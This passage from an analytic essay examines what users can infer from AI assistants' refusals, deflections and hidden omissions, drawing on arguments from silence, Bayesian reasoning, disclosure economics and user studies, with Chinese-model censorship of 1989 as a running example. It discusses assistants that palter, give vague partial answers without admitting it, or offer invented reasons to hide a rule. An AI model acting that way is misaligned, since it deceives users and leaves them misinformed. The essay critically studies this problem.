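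Grice's theory, though, applies only when the speaker thinks the listener can work out what he means. A filter that replaces a reply with an error message can't think this, and the company that installed it may prefer that users infer nothing. The user can still treat the message as evidence, as a doctor treats a rash, but then the user has to ask what usually causes such messages.

### "If that were true, I would have heard"

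Historians argue from silence when a source doesn't mention an event it should have mentioned, and they conclude that the event didn't happen. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes the philosopher Timothy McGrew's way of measuring the strength of such arguments. A historian estimates how likely the author would have been to notice the event if it had happened, how likely the author would then have been to record it, and how likely the record would have been to survive for historians to read.

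The three probabilities multiply, so the argument weakens quickly as they fall. Suppose a historian is initially 50 per cent confident that the event never happened. If all three probabilities are 0.9, the source's silence should raise that confidence to 79 per cent. If all three are 0.67, which still sounds fairly favourable, it should rise to less than 60 per cent.

Milstead applies the method to Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. Such a mention would reach us only after six steps, since Papias and Eusebius each had to notice the relevant fact and write it down, and both records had to survive. If each step has a probability of 0.6, Eusebius's silence raises a 50 per cent belief that Papias did not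 know these Gospels to only about 51 per cent.

An assistant is a second-hand witness too. Somebody had to write about the event, the text had to get into the training data, the model had to learn it, and the assistant has to be willing to repeat it. Online censorship weakens the second step for Chinese-language sources, as Pan and Xu pointed out. A rule against discussing the event destroys the last one. If the first three steps each have a probability of 0.9 but the assistant would mention the event only 5 per cent of the time, its silence should again move a belief of 50 per cent to about 51. (The figures are invented.)

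The philosopher Sanford Goldberg used the everyday form of the argument as the title of a 2011 essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, and also wrote about it for the Illinois Times. A fan worried that a team will trade its star player can reasonably conclude from the absence of news that it hasn't yet done so, because reporters would cover the trade at once. A friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades, but it had, with little news coverage.

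Goldberg's friend overestimated how much the news covers slow improvements. A user of an assistant can make a similar mistake with better reason. If the assistant has given her full and accurate answers about the French Revolution and the Suez crisis, she has good grounds to expect it to mention a massacre if one occurred. Its reliability on other subjects makes a hidden omission on this one more misleading. Her inference from its silence is reasonable, but it fails because the assistant follows a rule to avoid the subject, which she had no reason to suspect.

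*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) instead evaluates arguments from silence by how much authority the person arguing seems to have and how willing the audience is to accept the argument. These criteria may help explain why some arguments from silence persuade people. But a user can regard an assistant as a great authority and still be wrong about whether it would have spoken.

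### A refusal in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the general method for deciding how far any evidence, including silence, should change a belief. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, write it in terms of odds. For a hypothesis H:

P(H given silence) / P(not H given silence) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(silence given H) / P(silence given not H)]

The last ratio, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the silence would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if it were false. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the belief should not change. Young and colleagues illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Nobody would have seen the teapot whether or not it existed, so the lack of sightings is no evidence. They contrast this with a person who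 says nothing when accused of having an affair. An innocent partner would be more likely to deny it, so the silence supports the accusation.

The following example applies the rule to an assistant, using illustrative starting figures that don't come from an audit. A user asks about a historical event she knows little about, and the assistant refuses to answer and gives no reason. She considers three possibilities: the event may be well documented and freely discussed, it may be disputed, or someone may be suppressing information about it.

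| Possibility | Belief before asking | Chance of a refusal | Belief after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented and freely discussed | 60% | 2% | 9% |
| Disputed | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| Suppressed | 10% | 60% | 45% |

To get the last column, she multiplies each prior belief by the chance of a refusal, which gives 0.012, 0.06 and 0.06, and then divides each result by their total, 0.132. After the refusal, free discussion is unlikely, and dispute and suppression are equally likely. She began by thinking suppression a third as likely as dispute, but suppression is three times as likely to produce a refusal.

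She then asks a matching question about a similar event in another country, and the assistant answers it fully. The next table starts again from her original beliefs and shows the combined effect of both replies.

| Possibility | Belief before asking | Chance of a refusal here and an answer there | Belief after both replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented and freely discussed | 60% | 1% | 8% |
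| Disputed | 30% | 5% | 21% |
| Suppressed | 10% | 50% | 70% |

The assistant's answer about the other country is mainly evidence against the dispute explanation. An assistant that is cautious about controversial history should be cautious about both events, whereas one that protects a particular government has no reason to refuse the second question. If the assistant had refused both questions, she would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions, with about 74 per cent for dispute and 16 per cent for suppression. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they moved identical requests from Qingdao to Lisbon.

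Asking the same question twice is much less useful. If she treated a second identical refusal as fresh evidence, her belief in suppression would rise from 45 to 75 per cent. But if a fixed rule caused the first refusal, it would also cause the second, so the repetition mostly shows that the refusal wasn't an accident.

The calculation also depends on which explanations she considered. Her list omits a filter that blocks harmless questions by mistake, and DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall shows that she may need to include one. Adding it would lower the probability of the other explanations, including suppression.

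### When silence reveals the worst

Economists have a much stronger result, in which silence fully reveals what the silent person knows. Suppose a shop sells closed boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but may not lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a rational buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. If it held three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" on it and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

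The seller with the fullest box labels it to get the highest price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box isn't the fullest, so the seller with the next fullest box gains by labelling it too, and so on down to the empty one. Economists call this process unravelling.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If buyers underestimate the product, the salesman will reveal the facts that correct them, so no product stays underestimated. Buyers who reason correctly are also right on average, so they cannot overestimate some products unless they underestimate others. They must therefore value every product as they would if the salesman had disclosed everything. They do this by assuming that a salesman withholds information only when it is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

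The result depends on strict conditions. In Grossman's model, buyers can check every statement at no cost, and they know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledges that buyers in his model can in effect verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know", so they can always detect concealment.

Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyers assume that the facts he leaves out are no better than the worst one he reports. A user could read a Chinese model's short account of internet regulation the same way and assume that whatever it omits is less flattering to the government, but only if she already knows which side the model's selection of facts favours.

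*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models senders, in this case company managers, who may have nothing to disclose. Managers with good news announce it, while those with bad news keep quiet, and investors cannot tell them apart from managers who have no news.

In the apple example, suppose every number of apples is equally likely and there is an even chance that the seller hasn't counted them. Buyers should value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples instead of none. Sellers who know they have more than 41 will say so, and those who know they have fewer will stay silent. Even if only one seller in ten hasn't counted, an unlabelled box is still worth about 24 apples.

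A third model seems closer to how a cautious company behaves. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe a sender who dislikes risk and doesn't know what the audience wants. A politician with a very high income, for example, may impress some voters and offend others by publishing a tax return. Senders with extreme information stay silent because disclosure is risky, while those with middling information disclose it. The audience can then infer from silence that the information is extreme, but not in which direction. A chatbot's maker faces similar uncertainty when it doesn't know whether the person asking about a president supports or detests him, or whether a regulator will read the reply.

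### Why a refusal may say nothing about the event

Grossman's seller, Dye's manager and Bond and Zeng's politician all look at their information before deciding whether to speak, so their silence depends on what they found. None of these models describes an assistant that refuses every question on a forbidden topic, because that assistant gives the same refusal whatever the truth is.

Other conditions also fail for AI assistants. Grossman assumes that the seller cannot lie, but a model can give false answers, such as describing Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Milgrom assumes that buyers notice when information is missing, but a user cannot notice an omission hidden by a fluent answer. The apple seller also loses money by staying silent, whereas a company under Chinese rules loses more by answering.

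Dye's model fits best where the user doubts that the assistant has the information, because she can then explain its silence without assuming that it is withholding something. But an assistant that lacks the information may make up an answer instead of staying silent. If the user knows that the assistant has the information and that a rule blocks it, the doubt behind Dye's result disappears, but she still can't learn anything about the information from the refusal.

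Suppose a company orders its assistant to refuse all questions about Beijing in June 1989. The assistant would refuse in the same words whether or not soldiers had killed protesters. The likelihood ratio for the killings is therefore 1, and the refusal should not change the user's belief about them. It should, however, make her much more confident that the company has such a rule. If she thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a rule, and that an assistant without one would refuse only 2 per cent of the time, then a refusal is 50 times as likely with the rule as without it. Her belief in the rule should rise from 10 to about 85 per cent.

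This is also true when no censor is involved. A reader who saw that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the passage about the Biden family's car crash could learn something about the filter, but not whether the crash happened.

Young and colleagues make a related exception for people. In their model, silence usually comes from a conflict between what the speaker wants others to believe and the need to be accurate. If lying is illegal in parliament and a finance minister stays silent when asked whether the government's tax reform worked, the listener should suspect that it didn't. (Participants in the first of their two studies reasoned much as the model predicted.) That inference weakens if the minister has a separate reason to keep quiet, such as a court case. They mention total bans on speech as another constraint that their model would have to include.

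The remaining difficulty is that someone chose the forbidden topics. A government that had done nothing wrong in June 1989 would have less reason to ban the subject, so the ban itself may be evidence about the event. If a government is three times as likely to ban discussion of a massacre that happened as of one that didn't, learning of the ban should raise a listener's belief that it happened from 50 to 75 per cent. This is evidence about the government's motives, and it can be much weaker than it feels, because governments also ban false rumours, insults and calls to protest. The grounds that Pan and Xu summarised from China's Article 4, such as harm to the nation's image, can apply to both true and false statements.

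The user with three possibilities in mind can work out how likely it is that the event happened. Suppose she would be 99 per cent sure that it happened if it were well documented, 50 per cent sure if it were disputed, and 90 per cent sure if someone were suppressing it. Before asking, she is about 83 per cent sure overall. The first refusal lowers this to 73 per cent, because a dispute now seems more likely. The full answer about the other country raises it to 82 per cent. Her belief in suppression has risen from 10 to 70 per cent, but her belief in the event has barely changed. If she had stopped after the first refusal, she would have been less sure that the event happened, without making any mistake in her reasoning.

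## Do people notice what an answer leaves out?

The user in that example knew that the assistant had refused. If it had given her a fluent but incomplete answer, she would have had to notice the gap before she could reason about it. Laboratory experiments that did not involve AI assistants suggest that many people don't notice such gaps, or give them too little weight, even when they know how someone selected the information they see. There seems to be no published test of whether ordinary users spot a political or historical omission in a chatbot's answer, so the closest evidence comes from other subjects, such as medical notes and privacy policies.

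### Too much trust in a silent sender

In theory, a rational listener should assume the worst when someone with an interest in the matter stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld.

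The receivers believed the hidden information was better than it was. Their actions closely followed the beliefs they stated, so careless play is a poor explanation for their choices. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Receivers who keep learning what senders hid can become more suspicious in later rounds. Someone who asks an assistant about 1989 usually doesn't find out later what the answer left out.

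### Judging by what is on the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied a case closer to a partial answer, in which people see some of the evidence and have to remember that there is more. A computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed her all the remaining numbers that fitted her guess, and added others only if fewer than three did. Enke explained this rule in advance, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

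In one task, the first number was 150 and the source then showed 110, 150 and 110. The average of those four is 130. But two numbers were missing, and under the rule both had to be below 100. The best guess for each is 70, the average of 50, 70 and 90, which brings the estimate down to 110. The median estimate among the 74 people who did this version was 120. A control group of 38 also saw the two 70s, and their median was 110.

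Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means fully allowing for the missing numbers and 1 means ignoring them. Across eight tasks, people who saw selected evidence scored on average about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. But 87 per cent of the participants who answered consistently either corrected fully for the missing numbers or did not correct at all.

When Enke asked participants for the average of ten draws that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 per cent got it right, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Another 72 people did the same tasks with an on-screen hint to pay attention to the draws that the source had not shown. With the hint, average neglect was 0.3 instead of 0.5, and median neglect was 0.1 instead of 0.5. Many participants, then, had not thought of the missing numbers.

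Participants also neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to work with. In one comparison, the hidden numbers were always 70, but some participants saw only 130s while others saw awkward numbers such as 104, 128 and 148. The second group neglected the hidden numbers more, although these were no harder to work out. A user following a dense account of Chinese politics may likewise have little attention left for what it leaves out.

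Unlike Jin and colleagues, Enke found no sign that feedback helped. Seventy-five participants first did six extra tasks, learning the true averages after every second one, but they neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. Three rounds of feedback may have been too few. Even the best possible estimate was often wrong, so participants may also have blamed bad luck. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024, *Everyday Econometricians*) later found the same basic error, with participants strongly neglecting selection in an investment game where they could learn from other players' results.

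### A dodge that sounds like an answer

Politicians often avoid a question by answering a different one. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested when listeners notice. They staged a political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, and they changed only the question. Some listeners heard a question about health care, others heard one about illegal drug use, and in one study some heard one about the War on Terror. Listeners then tried to pick the question the speaker had been asked from a list of four. Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if the listener picked correctly.

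When the question was about health care, between 78 and 95 per cent of listeners recalled it. The table shows the results for questions about other topics.

| Study | Listeners in the study | Question and condition | Recalled the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | Drugs, no special instructions | 39% |
| 1 | | Drugs, with instructions to consider whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
| 1 | | Drugs, with instructions to check whether the speakers answered | 69% |
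| 2 | 243 | Drugs | 54% |
| 2 | | War on Terror | 70% |
| 3 | 275 | Drugs | 67% |
| 4 | 288 | Drugs, question not on screen | 39% |
| 4 | | Drugs, question on screen during the answer | 88% |

In the first study, 40 per cent of the people who heard the question about drugs later believed it had been about health care. The two subjects are close enough for the answer to sound relevant. Rogers and Norton think that listeners are also considering whether they like and trust the speaker. The first study supports this, since listeners given no instructions did about as badly as those told to judge the speakers, while those told to check the answers did much better.

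Listeners rated the speaker about as highly when he dodged a question by answering a similar one as when he answered the question he was asked. On a six-point scale covering trust, liking, honesty and capability, they gave him 3.28 when he dodged a question about drugs and 3.46 when he answered the question, a difference small enough to be chance. He scored only 2.75 when he dodged a question about the War on Terror. In the third study, he scored lower when he answered the right question with plenty of "um"s and "uh"s (2.78) than when he fluently answered the wrong one (3.24). Assistants hardly ever stumble, so their replies lack one of the cues that lowered this speaker's ratings.

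The exact rates are uncertain. The first, third and fourth studies used the same clips, yet recall of the question about drugs was 39 per cent in two of them and 67 per cent in the other. Guessing alone would produce 25 per cent, so unaided recall is probably lower than these figures. But a listener might also notice a dodge at the time and then forget the question.

### From a debate to a chat window

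A chat window normally keeps the user's question visible above the reply, much as in the condition where 88 per cent of listeners recalled the question. The user also wrote the question, whereas people in the debate studies were only watching. Rogers and Norton were unsure how taking part in the conversation would affect the results. An employer questioning an employee has more reason to want the truth than a television viewer does, but taking part also uses up attention.

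People therefore probably notice an assistant's blunt deflections more often than those listeners noticed dodges. Sightseeing tips in reply to a question about Tiananmen Square are at least as far off the subject as health care is from the War on Terror. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 declared that Taiwan has always belonged to China. That reply is closer to the dodge about drugs, because it shares the subject of the question and an inattentive reader could take it for an answer.

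Keeping the question in view helps much less when an omission is hidden. A reply that describes the student protests and says they "came to an end in early June" is about the right event and answers the question. Enke's experiment is a better guide here, although the user's task is in some ways harder. Enke's participants knew that there were six numbers and how the source chose which ones to show, whereas the user doesn't know how many important facts there are or whether anyone has made a rule about them.

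Users may also have advantages that Enke's participants lacked. Some already know part of the history. Others distrust Chinese products on political subjects, and that suspicion might work like Enke's hint, reminding them to think about what is missing. This would be easy to test by giving people the same incomplete answer and telling only half of them which company's model wrote it.

### Is an apology harder to notice than a blocked page?

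Pan and Xu argue that censorship by an assistant is less obvious than older kinds. Deleting a post or blocking a website removes something, but an assistant usually still replies, perhaps with an apology, a justification for not answering or even false information. They think this could make censorship harder to recognise, so that it shapes what people believe and do without their noticing. Their argument would apply even better to a fluent answer that leaves something out than to their own examples.

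They also expect less informed users to lose the most. People who follow politics may ask a chatbot a sensitive question mainly to test it, and they learn little from the reply. People who know less often want basic facts or an explanation, so a refusal or an inaccurate answer keeps them from learning. Some may not know that they are using a Chinese model, since companies outside China build products on these models.

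This is only an argument, because Pan and Xu counted refusals and errors in models' replies but did not test what users noticed or learned.

The part about apologies is the least convincing. A user who reads "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" knows that she didn't get an answer, though the apology may well hide the motive for withholding it. By contrast, people who never saw a deleted post have no reason to miss it. False statements and partial answers can hide both the motive and the fact that something is missing.

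*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) similarly argues that when a model palters, meaning it uses true statements to create a false impression, fact-checkers cannot flag any single claim as false and users may not recognise what the model is doing. The point about users is also a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because the usual advice to check an assistant's claims does not help when every claim is correct.

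It is plausible that less informed users notice fewer omissions, because people need some idea of what belongs in an answer before they can miss it. The one relevant result from the debate studies doesn't support this, since Rogers and Norton found that people who had voted in the 2008 presidential election were no better at detecting dodges than those who hadn't. But voting is a crude measure of interest in politics, and it doesn't show how much someone knows about drug policy, let alone Chinese history.

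### Who finds the omissions in AI answers?

Medical researchers have studied omissions by language models more closely, because a summary that leaves out an allergy or a test result can harm a patient. *OmitEHR* (2026) explains that omissions are harder to find than false statements because a reader can check each claim on the page but has no fixed list of what might be missing.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) shows how large this difference can be, though it tested AI systems, not people. The researchers had language models grade clinical notes and faulty copies of them, using the transcript of the medical consultation. Some copies left out a fact from the consultation, while others contained an error. In the best of eight standard set-ups, the models scored the copy with an error below the sound note about 94 per cent of the time, but did so for the copy with an omission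 only 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Most of the set-ups that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note scored close to 80 per cent on omissions. But the best method in the study caught just over a third of the incomplete notes without raising too many false alarms. An ordinary user can't easily copy this approach, because she has no transcript to compare with an answer about June 1989, and she would have little need to ask if she could already list the facts that belong in it.

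Experts can supply such a list from memory or from the records in front of them. *OmitEHR* cites a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions but only five unsupported statements. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to questions about scholarly work. All ten pointed out some kind of incomplete answer before the researchers primed them to look for it. Some answers lacked definitions or references, and some timelines left out necessary events. The same paper warns that a subtle omission can do as much harm as a major one, because the answer still appears informative enough.

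These results show that well-informed people evaluating an answer do find some omissions, but not what share they find, since nobody can count the omissions that every reviewer missed. The reviewers had also been asked to look for faults, much like the listeners whom Rogers and Norton told to check whether the speakers answered the question.

There is a little evidence about non-experts. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) gave participants a chatbot to answer questions about companies' privacy policies. In 12 cases among 368 replies, the chatbot ignored or left out relevant information unless the participant explicitly asked for it. This frustrated users, particularly those who wanted specific details, so at least some of them noticed. An omission is easier to notice when a user wants a specific detail, such as whether an app sells her location,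 than when she asks an open question, such as what happened in Beijing in 1989, and has no particular detail in mind.

### Asking again, or asking another assistant

Unlike a newspaper reader, someone using an AI assistant can ask follow-up questions. She can ask whether anyone died, ask what the first answer left out, or ask an assistant from another country the same question. If people routinely did this, the second answer would fill many of the gaps in the first.

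Follow-up questions sometimes work. The privacy chatbot's users got what they wanted when they asked for it explicitly, but that chatbot was not designed to hide anything. An assistant with a rule against discussing 1989 may avoid the follow-up too. If it refuses openly, the user can at least tell that something is wrong.

Comparing assistants is a better check, because different companies follow different rules. El Touny could see that Copilot's refusal was unusual after three other assistants had summarised the same documents. But a smooth partial answer, unlike an open refusal, gives people no obvious reason to look elsewhere. Comparison also fails when all the assistants leave out the same fact.

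How much either method protects people depends on how often they use it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) gives indirect evidence of how closely people check AI text. In the study, 1,501 British adults gave their views on political issues, and a model wrote a paragraph for each view. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23 per cent of the time, and most of the changes were small. Some of the paragraphs must have been good enough already, so this isn't a direct measure of carelessness. But checking an account of an unfamiliar event takes much more work than comparing a paragraph with your own opinion, as these participants did.

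*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) showed participants replies that used manipulative techniques such as excessive flattery. A few did not object, either because they doubted their own judgement or because they assumed that such models just work this way. One participant who knew very little about AI said they would immediately assume the AI was right. Although the study did not test incomplete replies, a user with this attitude seems unlikely to ask a second assistant.

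Warnings may help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people did a classification task with help from an AI system that made mistakes. Afterwards, 93 per cent of those who had been warned about errors reported noticing some, compared with 81.6 per cent of the others. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly, and a warning might just make people more willing to say they saw a mistake. Enke's hint is more relevant to omissions because it told people to think about what they could not see, and it brought their estimates closer to the right answer.

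Seeing a different answer doesn't always change someone's mind. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke showed participants the estimates of two other people who had done the same task and let them revise their own, but most kept their original number.

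## How do users interpret an open refusal?

After an open refusal, unlike a hidden omission, the user knows she hasn't got her answer. In experiments, people disliked refusals, especially short ones without a reason, and on average they were more satisfied with a wrong answer than with none. But these experiments measured opinions of the assistant and its replies, not what people then believed about the subject of the question. Some studies of human silence come a little closer to measuring such beliefs, because listeners reported what they thought the silent person was hiding.

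### Refusals with and without a reason

Many refusals are stock phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, counted 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72 per cent of them were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Two Llama 3.1 models also used fixed sentences containing "I can't". The word "can't" could mean that the assistant lacks the information or that it follows a rule against sharing it. Newer models vary their wording more and are more likely to give a reason.

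*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment on wording, compared four styles of refusal. One of its two studies covered requests beyond a model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that policy restricts. Participants found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style.

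*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted three of these styles, added a fourth and compared all four with full answers. Its 480 American participants each rated eight pre-written GPT-4o replies. The requests, for things like experiments with household chemicals or the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone, looked harmless but could serve a bad purpose. Participants imagined an assigned motive, either harmless or malicious, and then rated the reply on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each style's ratings differed from those of a full answer.

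| Style | What the reply does | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | Declines but offers related information | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | Gives a vague or incomplete answer without admitting it | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

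Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but only somewhat more satisfying. Redirection did about as well as an explanation, so the diverting style that was popular in the earlier experiment may not be popular for every kind of request.

Participants liked partial compliance best of the four kinds of reply. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that appears cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", which makes it close to a hidden omission. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that included reasons.

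Participants could tell that partial compliance gave them less than they had asked for. When asked how far the chatbot had complied with the request, they rated partial compliance 1.34 points below a full answer and a direct refusal 4.18 points below. The study did not test whether they thought the chatbot was holding back on purpose.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to keep people safe without annoying them. This makes some sense for questions about household chemicals, where the omitted details could hurt someone, but much less for a question about June 1989, because the answer would leave out the killings.

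Developers train models on people's preferences, so user ratings affect more than the individual conversation. The nine models in this study rarely used partial compliance, and the automatic scorers that developers use in training often ranked it the worst way to refuse. But a company that trained its assistant to satisfy users would have a commercial reason to replace refusals with vague answers, even if no government asked it to.

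### A wrong answer or no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared refusals with wrong answers. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and physics. The replies appeared on screen as if an AI system were typing them. Half of the answers were correct, and half were false answers written for the experiment by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. Some groups were told only that the system was unable to answer, while others were also given a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

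Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. In every group that saw refusals, they were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2, close to the lowest possible rating. Participants could partly tell good answers from bad, since they rated the wrong ones about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. (They did not rate refusals for accuracy.)

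Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may value a definite answer for its own sake. A more charitable possibility is that participants thought a doubtful answer, unlike a refusal, had a fair chance of being right. This would fit their accuracy ratings, which averaged 3.5 out of 5. Because participants saw equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the wrong ones must have averaged about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale.

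Giving a reason for refusing helped only when refusals were rare. Among people who met two refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Among people who met four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Four refusals in 18 replies is a rate of 22 per cent, lower than DeepSeek's on Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Explanations may therefore do little to satisfy someone who asks an assistant about one forbidden subject after another.

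The reasons in this experiment were also made up. Nahar and colleagues rotated the two explanations across the questions regardless of what the models knew, and every question had a correct answer. False reasons therefore raised satisfaction, which makes satisfaction a poor sign that an assistant has been honest.

The invented reasons match two of the beliefs a user might form after a refusal about 1989. "Not enough information" suggests that nobody knows what happened, and "conflicting information" suggests that the matter is in dispute. If an assistant gave one of these reasons to conceal a rule, it would probably annoy users less than if it gave no reason, and some users would presumably believe the explanation. Nahar and colleagues found no difference in participants' ratings between the two explanations, but they did not ask whether participants now thought the answer was unknown or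 disputed.

### Does a refusal affect trust in the other answers?

Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated answers from a system that sometimes refused as about as accurate as answers from one that never did. The researchers had looked for a difference because an assistant that sometimes refuses might seem to answer only when it is sure, which would make its answers seem more reliable. Participants also gave the systems similar overall ratings on a scale that covered trust, competence and usefulness. The researchers had planned the sample to detect small effects, so a large one is unlikely.

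Zheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since a direct refusal lowered people's willingness to use the chatbot again by almost three points out of seven. Timing probably explains the difference. Their participants rated this immediately after each reply, whereas participants in the other study judged the whole system after 18 replies, at least 14 of which were answers. A refusal can be very irritating at the time but matter little by the end of a long, mostly successful conversation.

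If this also holds for political subjects, a user who gets a refusal about Tiananmen Square may still trust the same assistant's answers about Hong Kong. It may not hold, because users have little reason to suspect that someone wants the answer hidden when a system is "unable to answer" a physics question, but they might suspect it when the question is political.

Reactions to refusals also vary with people's need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues found that participants who scored high on this trait rated the systems that refused about 0.4 points lower overall than the system that never did, while those with average or low scores showed no clear difference. High scorers were also worse at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. They might therefore be the users most likely to abandon a cautious assistant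 for a fluent one, and among the least likely to notice the fluent assistant's mistakes.

### What happens when the subject is political?

Nahar and colleagues deliberately left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion, and Zheng and colleagues chose their requests to test safety rules. No one seems to have published an experiment in which people ask an assistant a political or historical question, get a refusal and then report what they believe about the event. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by asking people how likely they think it is that a little-known massacre took place, having them ask an assistant that refuses to answer, and then asking for their estimate again.

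The closest political experiment tested perceived bias rather than refusals. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people led to see a chatbot as politically biased found it less persuasive in conversation. The stronger of two treatments lowered its rated persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, a modest effect. It also lowered people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions by 0.20 standard deviations and their general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10, so the effect extended weakly beyond the chatbot they had used. A refusal that made an assistant look partisan could have similar effects.

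Refusals can carry a moral message too. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed how chatbots refuse "unsafe" requests and found that they open with an apology but then tend to make the request seem more serious. Such a reply to a question about history might persuade a user that she shouldn't have asked. Zappavigna analysed only the wording, though, and users may not accept the message. Zheng and colleagues' participants found fault with the chatbot, rating a direct refusal 2.36 points less ethically appropriate than a full answer.

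### When a person won't answer

People can judge someone who withholds an answer more harshly than someone who gives an unflattering one. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on this. In one design, participants chose between two possible dates. The Revealer gave unsavoury answers to a set of personal questions, while the Hider gave equally unsavoury answers to some of them and left the others blank. John told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that the Hider was at worst as bad as the Revealer, yet people repeatedly preferred the Revealer. *Study suggests hiding personal information judged the worst by others* (2016) reports that some prospective employers preferred applicants who admitted to using drugs to applicants who refused to answer.

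This goes further than the "extreme skepticism" of Milgrom's buyers, who assume the worst about whatever a salesman leaves out. Someone who assumed the worst about the Hider would think the two dates equally bad and have no reason to prefer either. John and colleagues attribute the preference to participants' lower trust in people who had decided to hide something. Participants judged people harshly when the hiding was voluntary.

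Openly declining to take a political side can lead people to assume that the speaker disagrees with the audience. *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports 11 experiments, with 4,383 people, on reactions to people who openly declined to take sides on issues such as abortion and gun control. In one experiment, a public figure said that an issue was complex and that he or she couldn't take a side. Participants then guessed the speaker's real opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). The average guess was +1.11 when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative. The speaker used the same words in both cases, so participants must have based their guesses on the audience. A speaker who agreed with the audience could have said so without risking its disapproval.

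Participants also trusted a speaker less when he declined to take a side than when he openly disagreed with his audience. In one case, a businessman was asked whether American football players should have to stand for the national anthem. His trust rating was 3.48 out of 7 when he declined to take a side and 5.39 when he contradicted his audience. Even participants who shared the audience's opinion trusted him more when he contradicted it (5.01) than when he declined to take a side (3.25).

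In another experiment, 402 people chose a partner for a game with real money. One candidate disagreed with them about gun ownership and the other had declined to take a side, and 61 per cent chose the one who disagreed. When Silver and Shaw assigned the partners instead, people cooperated 73 per cent of the time with someone who disagreed and 71 per cent with someone who had declined, so distrust affected whom people chose more than how they treated the partner they got.

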